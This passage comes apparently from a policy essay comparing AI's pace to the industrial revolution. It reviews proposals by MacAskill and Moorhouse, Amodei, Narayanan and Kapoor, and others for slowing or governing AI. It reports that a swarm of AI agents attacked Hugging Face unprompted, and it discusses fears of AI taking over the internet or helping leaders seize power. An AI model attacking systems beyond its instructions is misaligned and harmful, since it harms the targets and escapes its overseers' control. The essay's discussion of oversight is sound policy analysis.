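But some problems may arrive before the AI that could solve them. A political or business leader might use moderately capable AI to seize control of a country. That leader would then control the more capable AI that came later, so nobody else could use it to restore the balance of power. MacAskill and Moorhouse think this danger comes earlier than a takeover by AI itself, because it would be easier for AI to help people who already have power than to seize power itself.

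Other opportunities disappear with time. Countries are setting norms for autonomous weapons now, and MacAskill and Moorhouse expect major agreements on the use of outer space by around 2027. The last important space treaty has stayed almost unchanged for nearly 60 years. Terms of office also last for years, so voters and company boards may already be choosing who will be in charge when the speed-up comes.

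Some agreements are possible only while nobody knows which country will develop superintelligence first. The United States and China, for example, could each promise to respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits if it gets there first. Each might prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's resources to a 20% chance of getting them all. If the value of resources to a country rises with their square root, and having them all is worth 1, the guarantee is worth about 0.45 and the gamble 0.2. Once a country has won, it has no reason to make such a deal and would have little reason to keep one. MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that making these promises credible is very hard.

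### What MacAskill and Moorhouse would do now

Much of their advice aims to help people make better decisions under pressure. They want developers to build AI tools that check claims and make forecasts, and governments to let officials who do sensitive work use the best models. They also want companies to decide in advance how AI should behave in rare emergencies, such as when a president gives an order that may violate the constitution.

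Because each advance may look modest, one proposal is to agree on a trigger point that marks the start of the speed-up, such as AI automating half of machine-learning researchers' work. Another is for those researchers to form a union and refuse to work for companies or governments that cross certain lines. They would have to unionize soon, because they will lose most of their bargaining power once AI can do their jobs.

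MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest three ways to slow the period of fastest change. A leading country and its allies could build a large enough lead to slow down safely. Governments could require safety tests before companies release new models, although this would probably take an international agreement. Developers could also improve AI algorithms faster now, which would leave fewer improvements for AI to make later and so lower the peak speed of change. But this would use up some of the time available for preparation, which they otherwise treat as scarce.

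They say that much preparation costs little if the speed-up never comes. This is true of training officials or agreeing on a trigger point but much less true of slowing AI development, so the comparison with home insurance doesn't justify everything on their list.

### From Hassabis's "fleet-footed" rules to a slowdown

McDowell reports that Hassabis, speaking at Stanford in June 2026, called for "smart regulation" that is "fleet-footed" enough to keep pace with AI, and repeated his prediction that AI will have ten times the impact of the industrial revolution at ten times the speed. If the whole transition takes a decade, rules that take ten years to revise will be out of date for most of it.

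Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, relies more on AI's recent record. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), he compares lawmakers to Treebeard, a tree-like creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to greet another tree. In four years, he writes, AI models went from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies, and Congress can take that long to pass a law. He also mentions the industrial revolution, but as an example of how many areas of policy a technology can change rather than how fast.

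Amodei accepts that early rules can be bad. He cites the Collingridge dilemma: people often can't foresee a technology's effects until it is too late to manage them easily. In 2023 and 2024, he thought detailed AI laws might create useless paperwork and miss the most serious dangers, so Anthropic supported laws that made companies disclose their safety procedures and report incidents. By 2026, he considered the dangers clear enough to justify mandatory independent testing and government authority to block unsafe models, as in aviation.

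He draws almost the opposite conclusion about medicine. New drugs typically take seven or eight years to get through the regulatory process, and AI could greatly increase the number of candidates. He wants regulators to decide now what evidence would let AI simulations replace some slow experiments. Slow institutions may hold back a benefit as well as fail to stop a harm, so the fact that technology moves faster than institutions doesn't settle whether there should be more regulation or less.

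In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei asked companies to slow the improvement of AI. He cited two recent developments rather than historical precedent. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being told to. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

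He thought "even an extra year or two" before models reached critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk if developers used the time to make AI safer. But he thought a delay in 2023 would have achieved little, because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of more capable ones.

Amodei calls his aim "pacing the frontier" and links the phrase to a public letter of the same name. His plan starts with giving outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, which Anthropic has promised to do. He then wants AI companies in democracies to agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, before an attempt to reach agreement with authoritarian governments. Since laws take time, he wants companies to start setting standards voluntarily (The Indian Express, *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*). Sam Altman of OpenAI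 and Elon Musk backed his call, and Hassabis said the direction was right but the details needed work (The Indian Express, *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race*).

President Trump rejected a slowdown and said that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto's newsletter *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. China's *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. Someone who expects rapid change could share Trump's objection, because a country that slowed down alone could quickly fall behind.

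The White House accepted some smaller steps. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei credits it with a hotline to China for reporting AI incidents and an accord that calls for measures similar to his outside evaluators.

### Fourteen days or many years

Amodei's second essay proposes legislation, including speed limits to stop AI from fully taking over its own improvement. Zvi notes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei presents these proposals as a minimum. But Amodei calls a pause "infeasible and undesirable", partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first.

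Anthropic promised to wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it to improve future models. Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers this hopelessly inadequate. He supposes that once AI starts improving itself, six more generations of models would be enough to reach dangerous abilities. Six waits would add up to 84 days, less than a quarter of a year. The real delay could be even shorter, because older models could continue the research. Amodei describes the wait as a small first step and an experiment.

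Eli Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues that even a year or two of slowdown would be too short. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the United States' lead over China. He therefore wants to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, then make a serious attempt at an international agreement. If that failed, he would resume as slowly as possible without losing to China.

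Amodei and Lifland both believe AI is advancing dangerously fast, but they disagree about how long it takes to make AI safe and whether China would cooperate. Estimates of British growth in 1800 can't settle either question.

### Resilience instead of restriction

In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor warn that defences against superintelligence could make ordinary AI more dangerous. If governments required licences for powerful models and banned open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, fewer companies would control AI. Only their staff would have the access needed for some safety research. More products would also depend on the same few models, so one flaw could affect all of them. Similarly, malicious programs spread widely in the 2000s because so many computers ran Windows.

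Narayanan and Kapoor accept that the opposite policy, encouraging competition and open models, also has risks because it could make a superintelligence harder to control. They don't think governments can solve this problem by compromising between the two policies, so they give priority to resilience, the capacity to limit harm and recover from it. They want early-warning systems, incident reporting, protection for whistleblowers and more technical experts in government, and call such measures "no regret" because they help however AI develops. They would also cautiously promote competition and open models, and they want governments to be ready to change course.

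Narayanan and Kapoor reject attempts to settle the matter by multiplying probabilities by harms, because there is no set of similar past events from which to estimate the risk. In the extreme case where AI would otherwise prevent every death in the world, delaying it by a year would lead to about 60 million deaths. Counting only people alive today, the delay would still be worthwhile if it cut the risk of human extinction by more than about 0.7 percentage points. The Indian Express reports that one Anthropic researcher resigned in September because he thought there was a greater than 10% chance that AI would kill everyone within a decade. Narayanan and Kapoor think the true risk from misaligned AI might be zero, so the calculation can support either delaying AI or not, depending on whose estimate is used.

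Governments still have to choose a policy, even if that policy is to wait. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that people with different values can accept and that do no harm if their assumptions turn out to be wrong. This is a sensible way to avoid serious mistakes. But if the danger is as great as Lifland thinks, this approach could also rule out the only measures strong enough to deal with it.

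Slow adoption doesn't protect society from deliberate misuse, because an attacker doesn't have to reorganise a company before using AI. Narayanan and Kapoor make this point themselves in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, and argue that the outcome depends on whether AI helps attackers or defenders more. Restricting access might gain only a few months before rivals or open models caught up, so Narayanan and Kapoor would put the effort into protecting hospitals, schools and power grids.

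They also point to the US government's past restrictions on encryption software, which officials feared would help criminals. The government eventually lifted the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping.

However, resilience requires legislation, money and cooperation between many agencies, and Narayanan and Kapoor admit that the American government is bad at this. They had yet to see concrete federal action even on measures that both sides support, such as transparency and auditing. This weakens the case for relying on resilience, because slow institutions could delay defences as well as restrictions.

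People can believe that AI is exceptional without wanting to slow it down. *AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a post on the forum LessWrong, rejects Narayanan and Kapoor's view of AI but suggests that their policy conclusions may be right. The reason it gives is that the West must not slow its defences while its adversaries get better at attacking.

### What people take from the industrial revolution

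The industrial revolution can also reassure people. In *Artificial Intelligence Is Scary*, a commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute, Schlott (2026) treats history as a reminder that technology makes lives better. That is largely true of industrialisation over two centuries. But it would have been little comfort to a hand-loom weaver in 1830, and policymakers who considered only the long run would overlook most of that weaver's working life.

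Kishtainy also uses this history to argue for government action, but he expects AI's full effects to take time. He thinks governments could use policy tools they lacked in the early nineteenth century to encourage AI that creates work for people, for example in education and health care. MacAskill and Moorhouse add that most of the problems of the industrial revolution weren't about steam engines or spinning machines. That is a reason to look beyond the technology itself, however fast it spreads.

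Cybernews' *We think we've seen tech revolutions before* reports that Brianna Rosen, who directs a technology policy programme at Oxford, considers past revolutions poor guides to AI's speed and scale, and thinks comparing them to AI gives people a false sense of security. This is a good reply to reassurances like Schlott's. It applies less well to Hassabis, who uses the comparison to convey how disruptive AI could be, although if the industrial revolution is a poor guide to AI, it is also weak support for his warning.

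Rosen bases her own case for oversight on present conditions. She says governments know little about unreleased models and have too few technical staff to supervise them. She also described a recent incident in which American forces prepared to board a ship, risking a confrontation with China, before realising that AI had made up the intelligence behind the operation. If her account is right, the incident is a more direct warning about rushed decisions than anything in the history of cotton mills.

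Other critics suspect company leaders of promoting their own interests. Quartz wrote that Amodei's earlier essay about the dangers of AI "reads as a positioning statement". Alberto mentions the view that the September essay is a marketing ploy before Anthropic sells shares to the public, but he chooses to take Amodei at his word. Ojha rejects the accusation in *Dario Dissects the Power and Peril of AI* and thinks Amodei feels a real duty to describe what he expects.

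These criticisms concern warnings about AI in general, rather than comparisons with the industrial revolution. A commercial motive wouldn't make the warnings false, but it is a good reason to want independent evidence and to look at who would gain from a particular rule. Amodei writes that coordinated pacing would let the leading developers work on safety "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Smaller competitors might reasonably ask whether it would also stop them from catching up.

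### Early rules, adaptable rules or delay

Suppose that, at today's pace, a new technology takes 20 years to go from the first clear warning to widespread harm, and an ordinary law takes six years to pass. The table shows which responses would be ready in time if technology moved faster.

| Pace | Time available | Ordinary law | Ordinary law, with a two-year delay to the technology | Agency that can change its rules in one year |
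|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today's | 20 years | 14 years early | 16 years early | 19 years early |
| Twice as fast | 10 years | 4 years early | 6 years early | 9 years early |
| Ten times as fast | 2 years | 4 years late | 2 years late | 1 year early |

In this example, ordinary lawmaking still works if technology moves twice as fast as today, but fails if it moves more than about 3.3 times as fast. At ten times today's pace, a two-year delay helps but isn't enough, while an adaptable agency is ready in time. A legislature would first have to create that agency, though, and if that also took six years, the legislature would have to start before the warning came.

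Lawmakers could also pass the detailed rules early, but without the evidence that the warning provides. This is the Collingridge dilemma, and a faster transition makes it worse. The best things to establish early are therefore those that don't require an accurate forecast, such as an agency's powers, its staff and companies' duty to give it information. The agency can write the technical requirements later and revise them often.

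Delay is most useful when people have a definite plan for the extra time and their rivals slow down too. But it can also postpone medical advances. Amodei mentions that his father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later. If AI speeds up medicine as much as Amodei expects, some patients would die because of a delay of a year or two, and the gain in safety would have to be large enough to justify those deaths.

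The proposals differ in how much speed they need to justify them:

| Pace at which they make sense | Examples | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Any pace | Incident reporting, technical staff in government, better protection for hospitals, screening of synthetic DNA orders | They help with risks that already exist |
| About twice today's | More drug reviewers, insurance for workers who have to take lower-paid jobs | Existing institutions can cope if they expand |
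| About ten times today's | Emergency powers to suspend AI research, international speed limits, early deals on sharing power | They are costly or hard to agree, but ordinary procedures would be too slow |

Some AI could be dangerous enough to justify strict controls even if the economy hardly changed. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in a year when American productivity was growing by only about 2%. The case for testing models therefore depends mainly on what the models can do, and it would hold even if Narayanan and Kapoor were right that economic change will be slow.

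The relevant pace also differs between policies. Drug regulators need to know how quickly new medicines are arriving, and employment agencies need to know how quickly firms are replacing workers. Policymakers considering limits on AI research need to know how fast the models are improving, and METR has already found that Anthropic's were improving 1.9 times as fast as before. A country could need emergency powers over AI laboratories long before it needed to change its labour laws.

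Governments could prepare the most expensive measures now but have them take effect only at an agreed trigger. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest the point at which AI does half of machine-learning researchers' work. This approach would cost little if the trigger were never reached, but someone would have to check quickly and independently whether it had been. METR's study of Anthropic took 11 weeks. If AI were improving ten times as fast, about two years of progress at the old rate would happen during a study of that length, so the evaluators would need to be inside the companies before the trigger was close.
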